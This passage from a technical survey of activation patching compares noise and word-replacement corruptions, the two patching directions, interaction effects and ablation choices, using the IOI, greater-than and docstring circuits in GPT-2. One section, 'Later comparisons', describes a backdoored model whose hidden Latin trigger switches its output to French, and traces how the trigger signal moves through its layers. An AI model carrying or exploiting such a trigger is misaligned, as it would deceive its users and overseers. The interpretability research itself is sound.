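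| Corruption | Measure | Helpful heads | Harmful heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
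| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Head 3.0 is a duplicate token head, 5.5 is an induction head, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 are S-inhibition heads, and 9.9 is a name mover. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which appear in the last column of every noise row, are the negative name movers.

Zhang and Nanda call these results inconsistent, but how much they differ depends on the measure. The lists of heads found with noise and with replacement have a Jaccard index of 0.44 by probability (four shared heads out of nine), 0.63 by KL divergence and 0.88 by logit difference. With logit difference, which they recommend, the lists differ only in head 3.0, probably because the replacement prompt ("John, Mary, Mary") still repeats a name, whereas noise hides the repetition.

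All the detected heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, but the longest list has only eight of the circuit's 26 heads. Two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 10.0, are missing from every list. Zhang and Nanda conclude that Wang and colleagues needed both path patching and extensive manual inspection to find the whole circuit.

The result for head 0.10 under noise is plainly wrong. In clean runs, it acts as a duplicate token head, which helps the model, but restoring its clean output under noise lowered the model's performance. The effect was also negative when measured by logit difference, though too small to count as a detection, and word replacement never produced a negative effect. Head 0.10 is in the first layer, so it reads the noised embedding directly, and Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention pattern largely disappears under noise. This explains why its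 output is abnormal in the corrupted run, but the patch restores the normal output, so the harm must arise in later layers, where the model combines one clean signal with many noised ones.

### How the name movers behave under noise

Zhang and Nanda examined the name movers' attention at the last position to see how noise affects the rest of the circuit. In clean runs, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After word replacement, they showed the same pattern with the two names swapped. After noising, they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other.

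Zhang and Nanda take the even split as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism. But intact name movers might also normally split their attention evenly when nothing marks either name as the repeat. A prompt like "John, Mary, Alice" would help separate these explanations. If the name movers divide their attention there too, the split under noise shows only that information is missing.

Zhang and Nanda also restored all the S-inhibition heads together, which is better evidence. Since these heads steer the name movers, restoring them should be enough to bring back the answer. It was enough after word replacement, where the normalised logit difference reached 1.04 and the name movers' attention nearly returned to its clean pattern. After noising, the score reached only 0.49 and the attention stayed abnormal. Missing information about the repeated name can't easily explain this failure, because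 the restored heads supply that information. Zhang and Nanda speculate that other damaged signals still reach the name movers. They describe the evidence as tentative, and it covers one task in one small model.

### Greater-than and docstring completion

In the greater-than task, also with GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda added noise to the last two digits of the start year or replaced them with "01". They averaged the results over 300 prompts. The table lists the helpful heads they detected, grouped by whether they belong to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found. That circuit contains seven attention heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1.

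| Corruption | Measure | Heads in the circuit | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Replacement | Probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | none |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | none |
| Noise | Logit difference | 7.10, 9.1 | 0.9, 8.10, 10.4 |
| Noise | Probability or KL divergence | 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 9.1 | 6.1, 7.11 |

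Zhang and Nanda describe the noise results as extremely noisy and inconsistent with the known circuit. They write that only heads 7.10 and 9.1 appear under both methods, but 6.9 and 10.4 also appear in both of their lists. When measured by probability or KL divergence, noise found five heads in the circuit, while replacement found at most four. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes head 6.1 in its version of the circuit, which would mean that six of the seven heads detected with noise belong to the circuit.

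Contradictions between measures are a more serious problem for noise. Head 6.1 counts as helpful by probability and KL divergence but harmful by logit difference. Noise also flagged heads 5.9, 7.6, 8.6 and 9.5 as harmful by at least one measure, whereas word replacement flagged only head 10.7.

The experiment favours replacement because Hanna and colleagues used the same replacement to find their circuit, so agreement with that circuit is not an independent test. There is also an error in the logit difference used on this task, which is the sum of the logits of all later years minus the sum for all earlier years. For a start year of 1732, there are 67 later endings and only about 30 earlier ones, so adding 1 to every logit raises the measure by about 37 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Taking averages instead of sums would remove the error. The error may account for part of the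 disorder under noise, although replacement gave a sensible list with the same measure.

For docstring completion, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the argument name that the model has to repeat, either by adding noise to it or by replacing it with a random word. They used 200 prompts and patched each head at each position separately. Nearly all detected effects were at the argument name or at the last position. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 were detected at the last position with every combination of corruption and measure, usually with the largest effects. The original study of the task had found that these two heads copy the argument name to the output. The table lists the other heads.

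| Corruption | Measure | Heads at the argument name | Other heads at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5 | 2.3, 3.5 |
| Replacement | Probability | none | none |
| Replacement | KL divergence | none | 2.3 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 0.5 | 1.4, 1.5, 2.2, 2.3, 3.7 |
| Noise | Probability | none | none |
| Noise | KL divergence | none | 2.2, 2.3, 3.5 |

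Noise with logit difference also detected two early heads at other positions and four harmful heads at the last position. Noise and word replacement agree exactly when measured by probability and differ most when measured by logit difference, the reverse of the order on IOI. No single measure therefore makes the two methods agree on every task.

### When probability hides harmful heads

A harmful head lowers the score of the right answer, so restoring its clean activation in a corrupted run should reduce the probability of that answer. If the corrupted run gives the right answer probability p, the patching effect can't be lower than −p, because a probability can't fall below zero. On clean IOI prompts, GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 0.481, and each corruption lowers it by a different amount.

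| Corruption of the prompt | Probability of the right name | Lowest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the second mention of the subject | 0.129 | −0.129 |
| Indirect object's name in that place | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Three unrelated names | 0.0005 | −0.0005 |

This explains why word replacement missed the negative name mover 11.10 when effects were measured by probability. The average effect over all heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a harmful head had to score 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027 to be detected. That would mean cutting the probability of the right name from 0.03 to 0.003. Head 11.10 scored −0.022. With three unrelated names, Zhang and Nanda detected neither of the negative name movers by probability, but they detected both by logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

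Noise does less damage than word replacement, so it leaves enough probability on the right name for a harmful head to remove some of it. Meng and colleagues' combination of noise and probability is therefore less likely to miss harmful heads than replacement and probability would be.

### Which tokens to corrupt

Zhang and Nanda also corrupted the first two names, either with noise or by substituting two random names, and left the second mention of the subject unchanged. Five of the six combinations of corruption and measure then detected all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). Replacement measured by probability detected only 9.9. With logit difference, both corruptions also detected the two negative name movers. No combination detected any other head.

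The change probably occurs because "Mary" no longer appears in the corrupted prompt. Restoring the S-inhibition heads can steer the name movers to the right position, but the name movers then copy the random name at that position. Only a patch that carries the name itself, such as the outputs of the name movers, can bring back "Mary". When the experimenter swaps the second mention instead, "Mary" is still in the prompt, and recovering it mainly requires restoring the signal that selects it.

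On IOI, the choice of which tokens to corrupt mattered more than whether to use noise or replacement words. Measured by logit difference, noise and replacement gave identical lists when applied to the first two names, and lists with a Jaccard index of 0.88 when applied to the second mention of the subject. But the lists from the two replacement experiments, which swapped names at different positions, had an index of only 0.33. Two published circuits may therefore disagree because the researchers corrupted different tokens, even if one study used noise and the other used words.

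Zhang and Nanda advise trying several choices, and recent studies do so. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how models count letters, with prompts like "The number of a's in apple is". One corruption changes the word to "ada", another changes the letter to "p", and a third changes both. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) examines how an irrelevant sentence before a question leads models to wrong answers. In Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, it adds noise at three standard deviations either to the question's subject or to the irrelevant sentence's subject and object. The same components processed the question's subject with or without the irrelevant sentence.

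### Restoring several layers at once

Zhang and Nanda also tested how much Meng and colleagues' practice of restoring ten MLP layers together adds to the peak. They restored each layer separately and summed the effects over the same window. For a window of five centred on layer 4, for example, they added the separate effects of layers 2 to 6. The table compares the highest values in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, using noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original traces.

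| Layers in the window | Peak when restored together ÷ peak of the summed effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Restoring layers one at a time produced only a weak peak, at layer 15. With other combinations of measure and corruption, restoring a window of layers together usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each layer alone. A restored window keeps corrupted information from passing through the MLP layers inside it, whereas a single restored layer sits among corrupted ones. The layers may also jointly perform a step that none can perform alone. Measuring the effect in probability could be a third reason. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 5% and each of two layers independently adds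 1 to its logit. Restoring either layer raises the probability to 12.5%, so the two separate gains of 7.5 points add up to 15. Restoring both raises it to 28%, a gain of 23 points, which is 1.5 times the sum even though the layers don't interact. But the excess also appears with logit difference, so the use of probability can't fully explain it.

A high peak from patching a window of layers is therefore real, but it describes the window as a whole. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

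### The recommendation and its limits

Zhang and Nanda recommend symmetric replacement wherever possible, mainly because they worry that noise puts the model in states that never occur in normal use. They would use noise only when the tokens don't align or no comparable prompt exists. To measure the effect of patching, they prefer logit difference, accept KL divergence, and advise against probability.

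The advice goes somewhat further than the results support. Replacement gave more coherent lists of heads on greater-than, and only noise reversed the sign of head 0.10. But on factual recall, Zhang and Nanda have no independent evidence of which layers matter, so a weaker peak isn't necessarily more accurate. They consider it conceivable that noise could produce illusory results, but explicitly don't claim that noise results are illusory or overly inflated. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) overstates this by citing Zhang and Nanda's paper as a demonstration that noise can lead to "illusory" results.

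Zhang and Nanda acknowledge that their experiments cover only left-to-right language models with up to 6 billion parameters and patch only from the clean run into the corrupted one. They also kept the noise at three standard deviations, so some of the differences between noise and word replacement might be smaller or larger at another noise level.

### Later comparisons

The closest thing to a repeat on a newer language model is in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), a study of a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The study used Gaperon-8B, which its developers had deliberately trained to switch from English to French after three particular Latin words. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues corrupted the trigger's nine tokens either with noise or with randomly chosen common words such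 as "the" and "of", then restored the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. They ran both methods on the same 30 prompts, with five random draws each.

Both corruptions differ from the ones Zhang and Nanda used. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the embeddings with noise of one standard deviation instead of adding noise of three standard deviations, so nothing of the original tokens remained. Their word replacement isn't symmetric, because it uses a string of common words instead of another trigger.

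At layers 7, 15 and 31, the recovery scores under the two methods were within about 3 percentage points of each other. This agreement is partly expected, because the last position contains most of the trigger signal by layer 7, and restoring it near the end of a 32-layer model must bring back almost the whole answer after any corruption. The result for the final MLP layer is more informative. Restoring that layer alone recovered about 62% of the effect under noise, and replacing words with common ones gave a result within about 3 points of that.

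At layer 3, restoring the same clean state recovered 1% when the trigger was corrupted with noise and 47% when it was replaced with common words. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the difference to the attention heads in layers 4 to 7, which assemble the trigger from its tokens. Noise gives these heads unusable input from the trigger positions, so they damage the restored state. Common words cause less damage. In a separate check, noise made the model produce degenerate text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code, in 6 of 10 cases.

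They conclude that the structure of the circuit is the same under both corruptions, including a recovery curve that rises most steeply at layers 4 and 5. The 47% recovery at layer 3 with common words as the baseline doesn't fit this well, because it puts the curve's halfway point at about layer 3. The two methods give the same results for where the signal ends up and which component turns it into French, but different results for how early it arrives at the last position. This experiment gives no new evidence about factual recall, the task on which noise and replacement differed most in GPT-2 XL.

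Golovanevsky and colleagues compared noise with paired photographs in BLIP and LLaVA-1.5, two vision-language models that answer questions about images. The photographs in each pair differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The middle MLP layers had large effects with the paired photographs, but only the last MLP layers did with noise. This is the opposite of the result on factual recall, where noise produced the peak in the middle layers.

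Golovanevsky and colleagues consider noise unreliable partly because earlier work had shown that middle layers are important. This argument is partly circular, because the work they cite, by Meng and colleagues, got its evidence from noise. They also ran a sounder check, using an image generator to alter one element of a photograph. The resulting pairs gave maps very similar to those from the real photographs.

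*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared random pixels, a black image and a white image as ways of removing an image's content in Qwen3-VL-4B. It restored the clean activations at the text positions in all layers and measured how often the model then answered correctly. Accuracy differed by about one percentage point or less on questions about objects' positions or relations, but on object recognition it was 81.9% with random pixels and 91.7% with either plain image. The test could miss differences between individual layers, because restoring every layer at once repairs most of the damage after any corruption. It also did not include replacement with another meaningful image.

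## Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, or the reverse

Most of the experiments described so far copied clean activations into a corrupted run, but Méloux and colleagues did the reverse when they scored individual connections. Clean-to-corrupted patching shows which activations are *sufficient* to restore the answer, and corrupted-to-clean patching shows which are *necessary* to keep it. The two directions are usually called "denoising" and "noising" respectively, which is confusing because causal tracing adds noise but counts as denoising.

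A component is sufficient if copying its clean activation into a corrupted run restores the answer, and necessary if copying its corrupted activation into a clean run breaks the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other.

### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. A component's value is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. C computes either A AND B or A OR B.

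| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | How this state arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | clean run |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | clean A copied into the corrupted run, or corrupted B copied into the clean run |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | clean B copied into the corrupted run, or corrupted A copied into the clean run |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | corrupted run |

Both directions produce the same mixed states, but the experimenter compares them with different runs. In an AND circuit, a mixed state outputs 0, so the answer is unchanged from the corrupted run but broken compared with the clean run. In an OR circuit, it outputs 1, so the answer is restored compared with the corrupted run but unchanged from the clean run.

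| Patched | AND, clean to corrupted | AND, corrupted to clean | OR, clean to corrupted | OR, corrupted to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | no change | breaks | restores | no change |
| B alone | no change | breaks | restores | no change |
| A and B | restores | breaks | restores | breaks |
| C alone | restores | breaks | restores | breaks |

A search that patches one component at a time therefore misses A and B in an AND circuit if it copies clean values into the corrupted run, and misses them in an OR circuit if it copies corrupted values into the clean run. (The original passage on the OR circuit twice has "denoising" where it should have "noising".)

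Heimersheim and Nanda cite a later attention head that depends on an earlier one as a real example of an AND structure. The two heads form an AND only if the later head also depends on something else that the corruption has damaged. If the later head only passes on the earlier head's output, restoring the earlier head restores both, and patching in either direction finds the whole chain.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" example

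Heimersheim and Nanda's circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" contains an AND structure. Head 0.0 copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". At that position, a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" if it receives both words. Suppose the corrupted prompt is "Blue Table". Copying clean activations into the corrupted run then has these results:

- Restoring the embedding of "Nobel" has no effect. The head copies it across, but the neuron receives "Nobel" and "Table".
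- Restoring the head's output has no effect, for the same reason.
- Restoring the embedding of "Peace" has no effect, because the neuron receives "Blue" and "Peace".
- Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize".

In the other direction, a corrupted value for any one of the four breaks the answer.

Restoring the neuron's saved output brings back the answer even though the head and both embeddings keep their corrupted values. That output already includes the effects of these earlier components, so the patch doesn't show their role.

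Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe the components found by clean-to-corrupted patching as a cross-section of the circuit. The neuron is one cross-section. The head's output and the embedding of "Peace" together form an earlier one, but a search that patches one component at a time would never include that pair.

A narrower corruption solves this problem. If the corrupted prompt is "Blue Peace", restoring the head's output is enough, because the prompt already contains "Peace". Clean-to-corrupted patching tends to find too few components and corrupted-to-clean patching too many. A narrow contrast reduces both problems, which is another reason to use one when exploring.

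### Components that compensate for damage

Redundant components behave like an OR circuit. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers in the IOI circuit at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Judged by the knockout alone, the name movers would seem almost irrelevant. The researchers labelled the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the knockout as backup name movers, but only four of these closely resembled name movers in the intact model.

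Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 had learned this compensation from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, and concluded that the guess was wrong. Their result shows that dropout isn't required, though it could still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2.

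McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of each layer in two ways on 1,209 CounterFact prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when an experimenter replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt and lets later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since replacing a layer's output removes its direct effect and can also disrupt later layers.

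When an attention layer was replaced, later layers restored part of the lost logit in two ways. Later attention layers contributed more. In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made layer 20 more important. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less once an attention layer had stopped promoting that answer. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. That 70% includes the weaker suppression by MLP layers, which accounted for almost the entire response at layer 23 of 32, although Heimersheim and Nanda attribute the 70% to backup components.

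If other components compensate for 70% of a layer's effect, a layer that adds 2 to the logit appears to add only 0.6 in corrupted-to-clean patching. Its effect is still detectable, but the layer may rank below one that adds 1 and has no backup.

Redundancy also makes it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits that can each produce the answer. Either circuit alone would reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly, although the model uses both. They test for completeness by removing the same components from the proposed circuit and from the full model, which should still perform alike if the circuit is complete. For IOI, removing random sets of components or whole classes of heads revealed only small gaps in performance, but a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09 in logit difference, or 87%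 of the model's original 3.56. The circuit therefore doesn't account for everything the model can do when components are removed.

### Interaction effects

AND and OR circuits are extreme cases of a general relation that Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive. Let h be a component's output in the clean run and h′ its output in the corrupted run. Let r and r′ be everything else in the residual stream to which the component adds its output. Later layers turn the sum into the measure M. Then

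clean-to-corrupted effect = M(r′ + h) − M(r′ + h′)

corrupted-to-clean effect = M(r + h) − M(r + h′)

interaction = corrupted-to-clean effect − clean-to-corrupted effect

The component changes by the same amount, h − h′, in both experiments; only its surroundings differ. In the AND circuit, the effects for A are 0 and 1, so the interaction is +1. In the OR circuit, the effects are 1 and 0, so the interaction is −1.

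Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the clean-to-corrupted effect the *pure indirect effect* and the corrupted-to-clean effect the *natural indirect effect*. Pearl's indirect effect, as defined earlier, is the pure one. The sum of Pearl's direct and indirect effects differs from the total effect by exactly the amount of the interaction.

If M responded linearly to the residual stream, the interaction would be zero. For the curved functions that real models compute, Vaidyanathan and colleagues integrate over the change in the component and then over the change in its surroundings, which gives

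interaction = (h − h′)ᵀ H (r − r′)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four states above. It follows that

|interaction| ≤ |h − h′| × |r − r′| × C

where C is the greatest curvature of M anywhere in that region. If both distances double and C stays the same, the limit quadruples.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, summarise the finding as interaction effects that grow with the distance between clean and patched activations. Strictly, only the upper limit on these effects must grow with distance. A large distance doesn't guarantee a large interaction, because positive curvature in one part of the region can cancel negative curvature in another.

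### The two directions on IOI

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, in which the corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names. Some of the average effects on the logit difference are below. Previous token heads give the induction heads information about the preceding word.

| Head | Role | Clean to corrupted | Corrupted to clean | Interaction |
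|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 10.0 | name mover | 0.82 | 0.38 | −0.44 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4.11 | previous token | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

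The direction of patching changes which heads seem to matter. Head 9.6 ranks second of 144 when clean activations are copied into the corrupted run, but third from last in the reverse direction, where it appears harmful. With the same reversal, head 8.6 goes from 133rd to first.

The S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed them are in an AND relation with the rest of the prompt, meaning the model needs both to predict the correct name. Restoring these heads in the corrupted run can't bring back a name that isn't in the prompt, as when Zhang and Nanda replaced the first two names. Corrupting them in the clean run, where the name is present, clearly hurts performance. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the circuit rank among the top 26 by the corrupted-to-clean effect, but only head 5.5 does by the clean-to-corrupted effect.

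Backup heads only partly explain why the name movers show the OR pattern. With the name movers intact, replacing the output of head 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25. With them disabled, the same replacement lowers the logit difference by 0.27, a change of 1.52. The corresponding changes for the eight backup heads total 1.06, more than half of which comes from head 11.2, which goes from harmful to helpful. Such changes need not add up exactly when several heads respond at once. The model therefore seems to compensate largely by suppressing the right name less, much as McGrath and colleagues found with late MLP layers.

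Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Head 9.0 could hardly have responded, since no name mover is in an earlier layer. The result for the other two is harder to reconcile with the label "backup". The choice of method may matter, because Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers by substituting average activations, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from a single corrupted prompt.

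The 118 heads outside the published circuit also interact with it. Replacing their outputs lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit's outputs are also replaced. On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, replacing the outputs of every head in the model lowered the logit difference less than replacing those of the circuit alone.

These are averages, and the effects vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the clean-to-corrupted effect across prompts was larger than its mean.

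### Why symmetric pairs make the directions agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that with symmetric replacement, the interaction collapses and both directions rank the heads almost alike. Some of this agreement may be due to arithmetic. For example, the answers to the prompts "John, Mary, John" and "John, Mary, Mary" are the two names in the logit difference. Copying an activation from the prompt that ends in "Mary" into the one that ends in "John" is corrupted-to-clean patching if the receiving prompt is labelled clean, and clean-to-corrupted if it is labelled corrupted. Swapping the labels also reverses the sign of the logit difference, so the effect is the same number either way.

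If every prompt serves as both the clean and the corrupted input, the two directions must have the same average. Interactions can still exist, but they have opposite signs in the two roles and cancel out. Zhang and Nanda used each factual recall prompt both ways, so their averages for word replacement describe both directions when measured by logit difference. Their noise results don't have this symmetry.

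Symmetric replacement can also cause patching to miss components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that it would leave all four induction heads outside the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second by the corrupted-to-clean effect when the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names. This doesn't happen with every symmetric pair, since Zhang and Nanda detected head 5.5 with every measure when they replaced the repeated name with the other name.

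The difference probably depends on whether the position of the repeated name changes. Wang and colleagues patched the induction and duplicate token heads with outputs from other prompts. When the position of the repeated name differed, the logit difference dropped by at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When only the names differed, it dropped by less than 8% of that amount. A symmetric pair that changes the names but keeps their positions would make these heads look unimportant.

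### What this means for Gaussian noise

Experimenters usually run causal tracing in only one direction, copying clean activations into the corrupted run, so a trace measures what a clean activation can restore while the activations around it are still noisy. The noise also moves embeddings a long way. In the idealised calculation for GPT-2 XL, noise of three standard deviations moves an embedding 2.1 times as far as a swap for another typical token. If both distances in the limit on the interaction grew by the same factor, the limit would be 2.1² ≈ 4.4 times as high with noise as with a token swap. This estimate is rough because later layers rescale the residual stream and the curvature may differ.

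Two results described earlier are consistent with this. Restoring the S-inhibition heads on IOI, or the layer-3 state in Kulumba and colleagues' backdoor experiment, repaired far less when the input was corrupted with noise than when words were replaced. The restored activations were clean in every case, so the state of the rest of the model must account for much of the difference.

A low value in a causal trace is weak evidence that the model doesn't need a component, because the component may work only with another that the noise has damaged. A peak shows that restoring an activation can repair much of the damage, but the model may not need that activation if it has other routes to the same answer. To test whether the model needs it, the experimenter can copy its noised value into the clean run. This takes no more computation than copying a clean value into the noised run, though it introduces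 an abnormal value into an otherwise normal run.

### Matching the direction and the corruption to the question

| Question | Direction | Corrupted input |
|---|---|---|
| Which activations carry the difference between two names or subjects? | clean to corrupted | a matched prompt that changes only that property |
| Which components does the model need? | corrupted to clean | a prompt that removes the feature they detect, such as the repetition of a name |
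| Can components replace one another? | corrupted to clean, one at a time and then in groups | the same |
| Does a circuit leave anything out? | corrupted to clean, for everything outside the circuit | varied prompts that change everything the circuit handles |
| Where can clean information repair a damaged subject? | clean to corrupted | noise, if no matched prompt exists |

Running both directions also yields the interaction, but requires one more patched run per component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend using the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. A negative value suggests redundancy, and a positive one suggests that the component depends on others. The sign alone can be misleading, because it is positive for both the S-inhibition heads and the negative name movers even though the effects differ. Corrupting an S-inhibition head makes the heads that feed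 it matter less, but makes the negative name movers less harmful.

Only patching components together can settle such cases. In the greater-than circuit, for example, disabling MLP layer 1 lowers the logit difference by 0.37 and disabling layer 2 lowers it by 0.52, but disabling both lowers it by 1.11, more than the 0.89 total of the separate effects. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, and the number of larger groups grows exponentially, so testing every group is impossible even in a model this small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the interactions in IOI because earlier work had already sorted its heads by function, but such work rarely exists for a new task or a larger model.

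## Replacing activations with zeros, averages, resampled or optimised values

So far, the replacement values have mostly come from one corrupted prompt. An experimenter can instead disable a component with a value computed from many prompts, or from none, which helps when a task has no matched prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of", whose tokens don't line up because the second prompt has an extra word.

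### What each replacement removes

Let A(x) be a component's activation on the clean prompt x, and let c(x) be the corrupted version of x. Let X′ be a prompt drawn at random from the dataset, and let E be the average over such prompts.

| Replacement | Value | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched corrupted prompt | A(c(x)) | what the corruption changed | everything else about this prompt |
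| Zero | 0 | everything, including what is the same on all prompts | nothing |
| Dataset mean | E[A(X′)] | what varies across the dataset | what is constant across it |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | E[A(c(X′))] | the same, plus features that only the clean prompts share | what is constant across the corrupted prompts |
| Random draw (resampling) | A(X′) | the link to this prompt | the usual range of values, with information about another prompt |
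| Optimised constant | the a that minimises the expected loss | everything that distinguishes one prompt from another | whatever fixed value serves the model best |

Li and Janson call a replacement a *total ablation* if its value does not depend on the prompt, and a *partial ablation* otherwise. A matched prompt gives a partial ablation because it shares most of its words with the clean prompt. Gaussian noise also gives a partial ablation because the experimenter adds it to the original embedding.

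Zero is the simplest choice, but it also removes the constant part of an activation. Suppose a head adds between 9 and 11 to the residual stream in some direction on every prompt. Later layers were trained with that contribution present, and setting it to zero moves the stream by ten times the normal variation around the average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and suspected this was the reason. When Li and Janson zero a component, they leave its activation at the first position unchanged, because that position holds the same padding token in every prompt and heads may attend to it when nothing else in the text is relevant.

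Replacing an activation with its mean keeps the part that is constant across prompts, but researchers must choose how to average over positions. If they average each position separately and the prompts differ in length, the means at late positions come from few prompts. At the last position of the longest prompt, the mean would be that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

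### The averages behind the IOI circuit

When Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), they replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over prompts that contain three unrelated names, such as "John, Mary, Alice". They decided against averaging over ordinary IOI prompts because every IOI prompt repeats a name. That average would still carry the signal that a name occurs twice, which the circuit is supposed to compute itself.

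They also took a separate average for each of their 15 sentence templates, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. Averaging within a template preserves the sentence's grammar, but like using a matched pair of prompts, it leaves out of the circuit any component whose output is the same for every prompt in the template. An example would be a head that only detects that "gave a drink to" calls for a person's name. The 26 heads therefore explain how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, but not why it produces a name at all.

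Wang and colleagues also left all the MLP layers running. In early trials, the model still did well when they disabled any one MLP layer other than the first, but it failed the task when they disabled all the MLP layers after the first.

### Causal scrubbing and the case for random draws

In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Redwood Research used random draws to test whole explanations of a model. The experimenter first writes a hypothesis as a simple diagram of the computation and states which part of the model corresponds to each step.

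Suppose a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, D is true if either check succeeds, and C plays no part. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should be able to replace its activation on the other. The same holds for D, which is true for both inputs, but not for B, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 doesn't. C's activation can come from any input.

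Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis permits:

1. Pick a reference input and start at the output of the model.
2. For each component that the hypothesis treats as important, draw another input at random from those that agree with the current one on the relevant step.
3. For components it treats as unimportant, draw any input at random.
4. Repeat this backwards until the input layer, then run the model on the resulting mixture of activations.
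5. Compare the average performance with that of the intact model.

If performance drops, the hypothesis is missing something. Unchanged performance is weaker evidence because, as Redwood Research acknowledges, the test can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

Redwood argues for random draws on the grounds that when researchers say a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task. This is a weaker claim than saying that nothing uses the output, which they could test by replacing it with enormous numbers. That replacement would severely damage almost any model's performance, because later layers may still need the output to have its usual size and spread. A random draw preserves the usual distribution of values and breaks only the connection to the current prompt. Zeros and means also remove the variation, which Redwood says can put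 the model into abnormal states and change its measured performance unpredictably.

Redwood also objects that the Gaussian noise used in causal tracing may have no effect on an activation much larger than the noise. This would be a problem for noise of a fixed size added anywhere in a model, but it is less of a problem for Meng and colleagues, who scaled their noise to the embeddings.

### A component with two values

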